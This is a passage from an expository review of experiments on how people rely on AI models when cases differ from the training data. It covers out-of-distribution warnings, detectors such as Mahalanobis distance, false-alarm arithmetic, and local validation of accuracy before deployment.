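Real users did better than that in a second experiment. Participants assigned sixty questions to a person or the AI, saw whether each choice succeeded, and then chose who should do an easy set and a hard set from then on. People were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The researchers presented the same AI to some participants as a human-like system named "Morgan" and to others as a "black box". The best choice was to give the AI only the hard set, which 55% of participants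 did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. Another 34% gave Morgan both sets, compared with 15% for the black box.

So even with Morgan, over half the participants learned where to use the AI. The improvement from 55% to 73% is based on only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers think many of those participants had misjudged which set was hard for people, so for the second sample the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

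Giving every question to people is a worse mistake than giving every question to the AI. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the best split between them gets 72% right, the AI alone gets 66%, and people alone get about 51%. Projection can also lead to the worse mistake, if someone sees the AI fail on an easy question and stops using it.

Dreyfuss and Raux found signs of this outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but that differed in how understandable the mistake would be if a person had made it. If someone asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food would not. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of the parents chose a link to the chatbot over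 a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing strange ones.

### Errors on one task and reliance on another

All this concerns people who lack direct evidence about the task in question. People who have it should ignore the model's record on other tasks. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether they do in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 611 participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a helpful hint for the easy crop, to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to find their own rule for the hard one.

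Participants saw the AI's predictions and the correct answers for both crops in twenty examples and ten practice rounds. In each of ten further rounds, they could hand either prediction, or both, to the AI. For some, the AI used the correct formula for both crops, so that nobody could beat it in the long run. For others, it used the correct formula for one crop and made large systematic errors on the other. The researchers also varied the random noise in the amount of water a crop needed, which was either small and constant or usually zero with occasional large jumps. The percentages in the table are the shares of predictions that participants handed over for a crop on which the AI was as good as possible:

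| Crop | Random noise | AI also good on the other crop | AI bad on the other crop | Effect of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% | Less reliance |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% | Less reliance |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% | No significant change |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% | More reliance |

The AI's errors on the hard crop made people rely on it less for the easy crop, where it outperformed nearly all of them. This was a mistake, since they had thirty examples of how well the AI did on the easy crop. Its errors on the easy crop increased reliance for the hard crop in one condition and had no clear effect in the other.

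The increase surprised Erlei and colleagues, and projection doesn't easily explain it. If people judged the AI as they would judge a person, failing on the easy crop should have reduced their trust the most. Part of the explanation may be that people compare the AI with themselves, as they seemed to in the speed-dating experiments. On the easy crop they had a rule they trusted, so a small doubt about the AI was enough to make them use the rule instead. On the hard crop they had little else to rely on. That could explain why reliance didn't fall, but not why it rose. Participants did report more confidence in the AI's predictions for the hard crop when it was bad at the easy one, so perhaps they thought it specialized in the hard crop.

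Both tasks involved watering a crop, so people may have formed a single impression of how good the AI was at irrigation. It is still unclear whether an AI's errors in poetry would affect how much people rely on it for tax law. The expertise was also artificial, and a real expert might separate the two tasks more easily.

### Learning where a model fails

A user who can't infer a model's weak spots from its scores could still learn them from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes those weak spots easy or hard to learn. They define a model's *error boundary* as the function that separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries.

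Their participants, crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Workers couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. For one worker, Marvin always failed on small circles. That worker first learned to distrust small red circles but kept accepting wrong verdicts on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

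Workers earned more when a single rule, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two such rules. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features. This may be because adding rules or features increases the number of possible error patterns. With three features of two values each, there are 12 possible rules of the form "red and square", but 66 possible pairs of such rules. With five features, the number of single rules rises to 40.

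Consistent errors make each case more informative. If the rule is that Marvin always fails on small circles, one correct verdict on a small circle is enough to reject it, but if the rule is that he fails on 85% of them, one correct verdict is not enough. Workers still improved when Marvin was occasionally correct on objects inside the rule and made no errors outside it. When he failed on 85% of the objects inside the rule and 15% of those outside, they barely improved, and the share who chose the better option stayed near 50%.

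That last result may understate how much people can learn. With these payments, accepting a verdict is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. In cases outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when all the errors fell inside the rule. Workers who always pressed the button therefore gave up little money and had little reason to work out the rule.

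Language models probably have error boundaries that are hard to find. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) says their performance varies even between similar requests, and that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. In the paper's theory, a model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can find where it is reliable.

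### From a hard exam to an easier task

People often infer that a language model that passed a hard exam will be more reliable on a task people find easier, but this follows only if the task is also easier for the model. Suppose an average person gets 20% of the exam questions and 80% of the easier tasks right, and a language model gets 80% of the exam questions right. In the simplest statistical model that test designers use, one test-taker's odds of success are a fixed multiple of another's on every question. On the exam, the language model's odds are 4 to 1 and the person's are 1 to 4, so the multiple is 16. The person's odds on the easier task are 4 to 1, so the language model's should be 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of success. If the two tasks are equally hard for the language model, it will get only 80% of the easier tasks right.

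The argument first requires that the exam score reflect skill. The score may not do so if the questions leaked into the training data, as some of those in SWE-bench Verified did.

Expecting a score on one task to hold on another also assumes that tasks that are easier for people are easier for models. This seems to hold best across a wide range of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from many models' results and finds that these estimates correlate with how long the tasks take people. One likely reason is that long tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%, whether a person or a model does it. An exam of short questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can finish a long job, even one that people find easy.

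Among tasks of similar length, human difficulty predicts a model's results less reliably. It did not predict ChatGPT's results on the school questions at all, and *RIDE* (2025) found a discrepancy between human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics and language models' error rates. People often find a short question hard because they never learned a fact or can't keep enough numbers in their heads. A model that has read the fact many times doesn't share that difficulty, but it may have trouble with other tasks, such as counting the letters in a word.

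Some evidence does suggest that human difficulty captures something relevant to how models perform. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) looked for signs of difficulty in the internal activity of 60 models. As reinforcement learning improved a model, the signal for human difficulty grew stronger, while the signal for difficulty measured from language models' own results grew weaker. However, an internal signal doesn't prove that models fail where people do. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one may get so many school questions right that judging it by human difficulty does little harm on those questions.

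A model that does well on a harder task may still do badly on an easier one that seems to be part of it, as arithmetic is part of calculus. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this with small neural networks. The easier task was to compute five sums from a set of records. The harder task was to predict a category using one of those sums and some information from earlier rounds. Networks that learned the harder task acquired only a patchy version of the easier one. Their average error on the harder task was tiny, yet on specially constructed inputs they put up to about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes. An exam may similarly use only some of the simpler skills in its subject, so a model can pass without the rest. Tsiokos says that whether large language models learn in the same patchy way is still to be tested.

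For a score to carry over, the exam and the task must also present the problem in the same way. *CultureForest* (2026) tested language models' reasoning about cultural norms. The best models scored over 90% when they could choose from given options, but did much worse with less guidance. Unlike many exams, most work doesn't provide options to choose from. The Oxford study of medical chatbots found a similarly large gap when ordinary people, instead of doctors, described the case.

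Even the ranking of models can change from one test to the next. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B beat the generally stronger Claude Sonnet 4 on one set of programming problems. It often succeeded by following the instructions literally, while stronger models made reasonable assumptions that caused them to fail the strict tests. Someone who chose Llama for that score might have got the weaker model for programming, though it might have been the right choice for a job that requires following instructions literally.

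The exam argument is thus strongest when the task is as short as the exam questions, needs the same skills and comes in the same form, but then it is hardly an inference from one task to another. Testing the model on the task itself takes few cases. If its accuracy is 80% instead of the 98.5% in the example, it will make two or more errors on 14 cases with known answers about 80% of the time. A model that really was 98.5% accurate would make that many errors only about 2% of the time.

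## Whether people can be warned

Users can test a model on their own task, or count its recent errors, only if they know the right answers to some cases. A warning could spare them that work. Some warnings are about a particular case, such as a message that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Others are about the model as a whole, such as a notice that it makes mistakes or a lesson on how it works.

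A useful warning makes users rely less on the model in out-of-distribution cases without making them rely less on it in the rest. In the earlier example, the model is right on 90% of in-distribution cases and 60% of out-of-distribution cases, the user alone is right on 70% of each, and 40 of every 100 cases are out-of-distribution. A user who always follows the model can expect to get 78 of the 100 right. If a warning makes the user override the model on 10 of the out-of-distribution cases, the expected number rises to 79. If the 10 overrides are instead spread evenly over all 100 cases, it falls to 77.2, even though the user now relies less on the model where it is weak.

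### Warnings about a particular case

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an AI's predictions when some cases resemble its training data (*inliers*) and others don't (*outliers*). In their framework, users add to or subtract from the AI's predictions to correct a bias, and the ideal adjustment is larger for outliers. They expected people to adjust inliers and outliers by amounts that are too similar, which they call *naïve adjusting*.

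A made-up example shows why this is costly. Suppose a model values ordinary apartments correctly on average but values unusual ones $200,000 too high. The ideal adjustment is zero for an ordinary apartment and −$200,000 for an unusual one. Someone who takes $100,000 off every apartment is $100,000 away from the best estimate every time. A smaller adjustment doesn't help if ordinary and unusual apartments are equally common. Taking off $50,000 leaves the person $50,000 out on the ordinary ones and $150,000 out on the unusual ones, which is still $100,000 on average. For any single adjustment between the two ideals,

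average deviation = |ideal adjustment for outliers − ideal adjustment for inliers| / 2

so the person can improve only by treating the two sorts of apartment differently.

In an online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers were 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than participants who saw only inliers or only outliers. So people could correct the AI reasonably well on outliers when they saw only outliers, but they had difficulty switching between large and small corrections.

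In a second experiment, some participants saw a warning whenever the features of a case made it an outlier, which reduced their average deviation from the optimum by 35%. An *endorsement*, which marked the inliers, reduced it by 28%, and showing both messages reduced it by 49%. If the unwarned participants did as badly as those in the first experiment, participants who saw both messages were still 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who faced only one sort of case.

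A general loss of trust could not easily have produced this improvement. By the arithmetic above, which assumes equal numbers of inliers and outliers, the average deviation would have stayed about the same if the warning had simply made people adjust every prediction more. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also report that the messages helped people differentiate their adjustments. This is about the clearest evidence that a warning can change reliance on unusual cases without making it worse on ordinary ones.

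People who saw both the warning and the endorsement did better than people who saw only the warning. This is a little surprising, because someone who knows that the system marks every outlier can treat any unmarked case as an inlier, so the endorsement should add nothing. Apparently, people didn't fully make that inference when a case was unmarked.

A third experiment used "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases whose features lie just outside the range of the training data. These are a harder test because a warning is either on or off, whereas a model's accuracy probably declines gradually. A case barely outside the range might need almost no extra correction, so a warning could make people correct too much. The researchers conclude that warnings and endorsements still help in such cases.

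Some of the benefit of a warning may come from making people pay attention. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from linear regression models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Some participants saw a "clear" model, with its features and weights on the screen, and others saw a black box. The models gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

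In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments followed by two odd ones, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model made large mistakes on these two. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting the mistakes than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. In a third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing how it worked no longer put them at a disadvantage.

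Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible explanations. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, so people who understood the model well may have anchored on its inflated price. Alternatively, the weights on the screen may have distracted them from noticing that the apartment was unusual. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a message flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers. People with the clear model again did worse than people with the black box when there was no message, but did just as well when there was one. Because the gap appeared even without the guessing step, distraction seems the more likely explanation.

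The message therefore fixed a problem that the extra information had created. However, this experiment can't show whether a warning makes people less willing to rely on the AI in ordinary cases. It was based on a design in which the unusual apartments came last, so participants saw no ordinary apartments after them.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested a score instead of a message. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely an input resembles the training data. The paper calls it a confidence score, but it does not estimate the chance that the result is right. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 192 people looked at simulated results from three health apps, which judged skin photographs, lung sounds and the movements of possible Parkinson's patients. Each app had a stated accuracy of 90%. Participants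 saw the score with some results but not others, and rated how much they trusted each result and how willing they were to make a medical decision based on it.

People trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less, even though the stated accuracy was always the same. The effect on trust was medium-sized (r = 0.39, on a scale where 1 is the maximum). The effect on willingness to act was smaller, at r = 0.20 for familiar inputs and 0.16 for unfamiliar ones. The participants were not ill, and nothing depended on their answers. High scores always went with familiar inputs, so the survey can't show what people would do with a score that was sometimes wrong.

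Participants also seemed to learn from the scores. After seeing all the results for one app, they looked at five new inputs and picked the ones they thought would score highly. The number of correct picks, divided by the number of inputs that were picked, scored highly or both, averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement recordings. People might therefore become better at recognising unfamiliar inputs on their own, at least when they can see what is in them.

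People can be correctly warned about a model's mistake and still respond wrongly. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had 130 people supervise a model that sorted photographs into cats and dogs. Participants had 18 seconds to check each batch of 15 images and fix any mistakes. Each batch contained five mistakes, all marked with a yellow border for low confidence. For half the participants, the mistakes were cats and dogs that the model had confused, while for the rest they were squirrels and other small mammals that the model had never learned to classify.

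People who saw the unfamiliar animals found it easier to understand how the model worked, and they responded faster. They corrected fewer of the mistakes, though the researchers had expected them to correct more. They were no less willing to rely on the model in future. Perhaps they worked too quickly, or found the errors so understandable that they didn't take them seriously. Every group saw warnings, so the experiment compares people's responses to two kinds of error and doesn't show how much the yellow borders helped.

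The best format for a warning is also unclear. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) compared short and detailed alerts in an experiment on chest X-rays. The detailed alert for an unusual X-ray included typical training images with and without pneumonia, so that readers could judge how unusual the X-ray was. But more detail may not be better. In a randomised experiment by Ruru Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions when they saw the AI's risk score as one of a few broad levels than when they saw the exact score. That experiment was not about distribution shift, but it gives some reason to prefer a plain flag to a score from 0 to 100.

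### Finding the cases to warn about

The messages in these experiments were always right about which cases were unusual. In practice, developers need a way to find such cases, and the confidence score that many models already produce for each prediction looks suitable.

Unfortunately, a model can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data. Harris and colleagues attribute this to a "closed-world assumption", which means that an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A classifier of cats and dogs typically computes a score for each animal and converts the two scores into a confidence:

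confidence in "cat" = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

The confidences in "cat" and "dog" always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "neither". Suppose a photograph of a squirrel gets a score of 1 for cat and −2 for dog. The confidences depend only on the difference between the scores, so the classifier gives "cat" a confidence of 95%.

A model's confidence can even increase as cases get further from its training data. Suppose a model computes the probability of a disease from a blood measurement x as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and that x was between −2 and 2 for every patient in the training data. Within that range, the probability never goes above about 88%. For a patient with x = 10, the formula gives 99.995%, even though the training data provide no evidence about such patients.

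Developers can *calibrate* a model, which means adjusting its confidence so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. But if they do this on held-out data from the original population, the calibration can fail when the cases change, just as the stated accuracy can.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. This saves time when the AI is right, but it also means that people check less carefully when the AI is confident about an unfamiliar case, which needs more checking. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its predictions. If that policy were still in use after the kinds of cases changed, nobody would look at the unfamiliar cases that the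 AI was wrongly confident about.

The same researchers found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Such users may need to be told that the AI is reliable on ordinary cases more than they need warnings about unusual ones.

A better source of warnings is a separate detector that compares each input with the training data. The simplest kind checks whether each feature lies within the range seen in training. It would miss the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet if the training data included some apartments that small and others with three bathrooms, because only the combination is unusual.

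*Mahalanobis distance* takes combinations into account. For two features x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ between them, the distance D is given by

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose size and number of bathrooms have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An apartment one standard deviation below average in size and two above average in bathrooms is less extreme in size, but it has a distance of 4.8 because it breaks the usual pattern of larger apartments having more bathrooms.

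Park and colleagues applied this measure to three medical neural networks. They measured how far an input was from the nearest class of training examples, using the numbers a network computes at each layer instead of the raw pixels or sounds. They also tested a method based on *Gram matrices*, which checks whether the correlations between these numbers stay within the limits seen in training. A third method, the *energy score*, uses only the class scores from which a classifier computes its ordinary confidence.

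The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs each method caught when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. A dash means accuracy could not be calculated, either because the input has no correct diagnosis or because the researchers had no matching labels.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Model's accuracy, familiar and unfamiliar | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
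| Skin model: skin images from an earlier collection | 92%, 74% | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| Skin model: faces | – | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Skin model: everyday objects and animals | – | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Lung model: recordings from another stethoscope | 79%, 2% | 46% | 42% | 7% |
| Lung model: sounds from YouTube | – | 98% | 97% | 8% |
| Parkinson's model: healthy people imitating patients | 82%, 27% | 98% | 99% | 70% |
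| Parkinson's model: healthy people walking, jogging and so on | 82%, 46% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The energy score did badly almost everywhere, which is more evidence that a model's own outputs can be a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. The skin model diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the energy score flagged none of them as unfamiliar. The score's inventors report much better results when they fine-tune the model for it, which Park and colleagues did not do.

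The other two methods caught nearly all the inputs that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most users would notice without a detector that they had photographed a face instead of a mole. The methods did much worse on the skin images and stethoscope recordings, which resemble proper inputs and are much harder for users to recognise as unfamiliar. The imitated Parkinson's movements were an exception. Park and colleagues acknowledge that inputs close to the training data are hard for all the detectors they tried.

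A detector that misses an unfamiliar case can do more harm than having no detector. Park and colleagues scaled their familiarity score so that every input within the detector's threshold gets at least 90 out of 100. With the Mahalanobis method, about 90% of the skin images from the earlier collection fall within that threshold, so users would see a score of 90 or more on most of that collection, though the model was right on only 74% of it. Park and colleagues' survey suggests that such a score would make people trust the result more.

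A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, because the inputs can all look familiar. Such a detector would therefore have missed the main cause of most of the large drops in accuracy that Liu, Wang and colleagues found in census and traffic data.

### False alarms and the user's own ability

Even a fairly good detector can make users less accurate if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose the user overrides the model on every flagged case. Then

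change in accuracy = q × c × (user's accuracy − model's accuracy, out-of-distribution) − (1 − q) × f × (model's accuracy − user's accuracy, in-distribution)

where q is the share of cases that are out-of-distribution, c is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of in-distribution cases that it flags by mistake. In the running example, the user is 10 points better than the model out-of-distribution and 20 points worse in-distribution.

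The next table combines that example with some of the catch rates that Park and colleagues measured. It gives the change in the user's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with following the model everywhere:

| Out-of-distribution cases flagged | In-distribution cases flagged | 10% of cases are out-of-distribution | 40% are out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 26% | 5% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
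| 46% | 5% | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| 100% | 5% | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| 100% | 0% | +1.0 | +4.0 |

When 10% of cases are out-of-distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate cancels nearly all the benefit of a detector that catches all of them. Out of 1,000 cases, the detector correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 45, and each false alarm does twice as much harm as a correct warning does good. With the weakest detector in the table, 45 of 55 warnings would be false. Users who noticed this would have good reason to ignore the warnings.

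Developers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more unfamiliar cases. Users could also do better than the table suggests if they treated a warning as a reason to look again rather than an instruction to override the prediction. The table's estimates are therefore pessimistic for experts who can check a prediction, but fairly realistic for people who can't.

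Everything so far assumes that users judge unfamiliar cases better than the model does. Liu, Lai and Tan argued that this is more likely after a shift, because the model's accuracy drops and it becomes easier for people to outperform. If people judged unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, those who ignored the model after a warning would have gained 2 to 5 points of accuracy in the two recidivism tasks. In the biography task, the warning would have been just as true, but people who ignored the model because of it would have lost at least 13 points.

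The warning "this case is unlike the training data" is incomplete advice. Users need to know whether the model does worse than they do on such cases, but a detector measures only how unusual the input is. To find out, someone would have to collect unfamiliar cases with known answers and test both the model and its users on them.

A warning can still help people who couldn't do better alone, if it leads them to do something other than guess. Park and colleagues had in mind consumers who photograph a mole in bad light or record their breathing with the wrong microphone, and could try again or see a doctor. Their example of a classifier trained only on pale skin is harder to solve. Such an app could correctly warn users with darker skin about every photograph, and better photographs wouldn't help. They suggest that warnings like these could at least show developers what is missing from the training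 data.

### General warnings and training

When nobody has a good detector, a developer can still warn users that the model makes mistakes. The warning is the same for every case, so it can't by itself show users which predictions to reject. It could make them check every prediction more carefully, which helps if they can recognise a bad one. If they can't, it can at most make them override the model more or less at random, as in the opening example, where accuracy fell from 78% to 77.2%.

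Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested general warnings under favourable conditions. In three experiments, participants classified images of tissue samples as healthy or affected by a fictitious disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images, but not for the last 25. Some of its suggestions were wrong, always in the same direction (either false positives or false negatives).

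The first experiment, with 175 people, tested the wording of the stated accuracy. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. Emphasising the errors reduced the tendency to follow incorrect suggestions more than emphasising the correct recommendations did. It also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias and keep making the same sort of mistake once they no longer had its help.

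Earlier studies cited by Vicente and Matute disagree about whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that it influenced how people used an automated aid for spotting a letter among other letters. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found no difference between "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". People in their experiments were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations when given either figure than when given none, but in the speed-dating experiments a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% increased reliance. Whether a figure lowers or raises reliance probably depends on what people would have assumed without it.

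In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, about half of the 198 participants read a general message that AI can make errors and be biased. The message reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. It also gave some protection in the third experiment, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who classified the images alone.

The warning worked in this task, but participants did better with no AI at all. This made the conditions favourable for a warning. Participants could apply the rule themselves by looking at the cells, so if they rejected a correct suggestion, they would usually reach the same answer anyway. A warning that lowers reliance in all cases does no harm to people who are better than the model in all of them. The results are much weaker evidence about cases where the model is usually better than its user, which is the normal reason for using a model.

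Training might help people judge better when to trust a model, since it can teach them what the model's mistakes look like. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tried this with debugging exercises. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. BERT, a small language model from 2018, gave them a prediction for each review and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews, did eight exercises, and then judged ten more. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set.

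In the exercises, 177 people examined the AI's predictions, corrected its highlights, and learned after each review whether it had been right. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without any feedback. The table gives the averages for the people who did the debugging:

| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
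| Agreement fraction | 68% | 66% |
| Switch fraction | 34% | 28% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

On average, people followed good advice less often after debugging, and they were no better at resisting bad advice. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

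However, it is doubtful that the debugging caused any of this. When the researchers compared all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant difference in how much reliance changed or in how much people relied on the AI afterwards. People may have relied on it less in the second set for some other reason, such as tiredness. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one. The common summary that debugging lowered reliance correctly describes the change from before to after, but the experiment doesn't establish that the training caused it.

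The exercise also addressed overreliance, but these participants already relied on the AI too little. Before debugging, they thought it had been right on about 6 of the first 10 reviews, when it had been right on 8. The researchers chose the exercise's eight examples so that the AI was wrong on half of them, to show its strengths and weaknesses equally. Anyone who took those examples as typical would have concluded that the AI was right only 50% of the time, but participants' estimates hardly changed. Training examples could still mislead people in this way unless somebody tells them how common such errors are in normal use.

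Neither experiment included a distribution shift. Vicente and Matute's AI had a consistent bias, and the hotel reviews all came from one collection. A lesson about shift would have to teach people to recognise cases unfamiliar to the AI, so they would need to know something about its training data. Participants in Park and colleagues' survey learned to predict the familiarity score from examples, which suggests that people can learn to recognise such cases when the differences are easy to see or hear.

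Chatbots often carry another general warning, a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that such notices might help people who can check the answers. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and it may argue persuasively for a wrong one. Some of the psychology students who discussed questions with GPT-4.5 had a much stronger warning, having just learned that it had been wrong four times out of four. Most of them still adopted its next answer when they felt very unsure, compared with only about a fifth when they were confident of a correct answer. A standing notice would probably have even less effect, especially on people who know little about the subject.

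## What follows for deploying models validated on benchmarks

An organisation can do more than warn its users, because it also decides which models to deploy and which cases to give them. The usual argument for deploying a model on the strength of a test score, seldom spelled out in full, goes like this:

1. The model scored A on a test.
2. The cases in use resemble the cases in the test.
3. If they don't, the person using the model will notice.
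4. That person will then correct the right cases.

Therefore, results in use will be at least as good as A.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. In the running example, a user who spots every out-of-distribution case and overrides the model each time gets 82% right overall, 8 points below the test score. To match that score, users would have to be as accurate on out-of-distribution cases as the model is on in-distribution ones, in which case they might hardly need the model.

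The evidence also weakens the assumptions behind deploying a model on its benchmark score, some more than others. The score usually measures performance on the test accurately, although OpenAI found faults in two programming benchmarks. It is much less certain that users' cases resemble the test, since measured drops in accuracy range from zero to about 60 percentage points. Users can't be expected to notice a drop without a count of the model's errors, and in some experiments they followed a model more where it was less accurate. Accurate warnings help people correct the cases that need it, but false alarms can cancel the benefit.

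An organisation can address each of the three weak premises separately. It can measure the model's accuracy on its own cases instead of assuming that they resemble the test. It can use software to look for changes instead of relying on users to notice them. It can also send some cases to people without the model's answer, so that nobody has to decide whether to overrule it. Measuring accuracy should come first, because if the organisation finds a drop before deployment, users don't have to discover it.

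### Measuring accuracy on local cases

The organisation takes a random sample of its own cases, finds out the right answers, and counts how many the model gets right. If the model's true accuracy on these cases is p, about 95% of random samples of n cases will give a result within a margin m of it, where

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin:

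n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy near 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or 196 cases. Smaller margins quickly become expensive:

| Margin of error, in percentage points | Cases needed for an accuracy near 85% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49 |
| 5 | 196 |
| 3 | 544 |
| 2 | 1,225 |

An accuracy estimate from 200 cases at the new site has a standard error of 2.5 points. If accuracy there differs from accuracy elsewhere by more than that, the 200 local cases give a better estimate, on average, than cases from elsewhere, whether the benchmark has 10,000 of them or an unlimited number.

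The test sample has to be random. Recht and colleagues raised the measured accuracy of ImageNet models by more than 10 points just by choosing easier images, and a hospital could accidentally do the same if its staff picked the patients with the clearest diagnoses.

An average over 200 cases can also hide a serious weakness. If 10% of cases are out-of-distribution, the sample contains about 20 of them, and an accuracy of 60% on those 20 has a margin of error of 21 points. Performance on rare conditions is even harder to measure. At a hospital where 5% of stays involve sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate, so the useful figure is the share of sepsis cases a model detects. To measure that share to within 10 points, the hospital needs about 100 patients with sepsis, which requires records of about 2,000 stays.

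Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that every hospital should test a medical model on its own patients before deployment and again at intervals afterwards. Researchers are supposed to follow external validation with studies of whether the model improves care, but Youssef and colleagues say such studies are rare, so external validation on one or a few datasets ends up as the final test. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they represent the places where hospitals will use the model.

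More external validation wouldn't fully solve this. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) expect a model's performance to vary because patients and the ways of measuring them differ from place to place and change over time. Performance varies most when a model's inputs reflect how a hospital works, as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model did. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

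They suggest starting with the hospital's past records, where the outcomes are already known. The model then runs in *silent mode*: it makes predictions about current patients, but staff don't see them, and the hospital later compares them with what happened. The hospital can fine-tune the model on the data from this phase. (It then needs new cases to measure the tuned model's accuracy, because the cases it used for tuning no longer count as held-out data.)

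Youssef and colleagues say another advantage of local validation is that it accounts for how staff respond to a model. Silent mode can't measure this because staff don't see the model's output, so a separate test with the model's intended users is needed. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, members of the public did far worse with the models than the models did alone.

### The costs of testing locally

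Establishing the right answers for a test can be expensive. In an experiment on how radiologists use AI, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid participants about $10 per patient and combined the opinions of five senior specialists to decide the right answer. At that rate, five opinions on each of 200 patients would cost $10,000 per site for each round of testing, and senior specialists probably charge more. Hospital records can supply some answers for free, but those answers may not measure what doctors care about, as the dispute over how to define sepsis in Epic's model shows.

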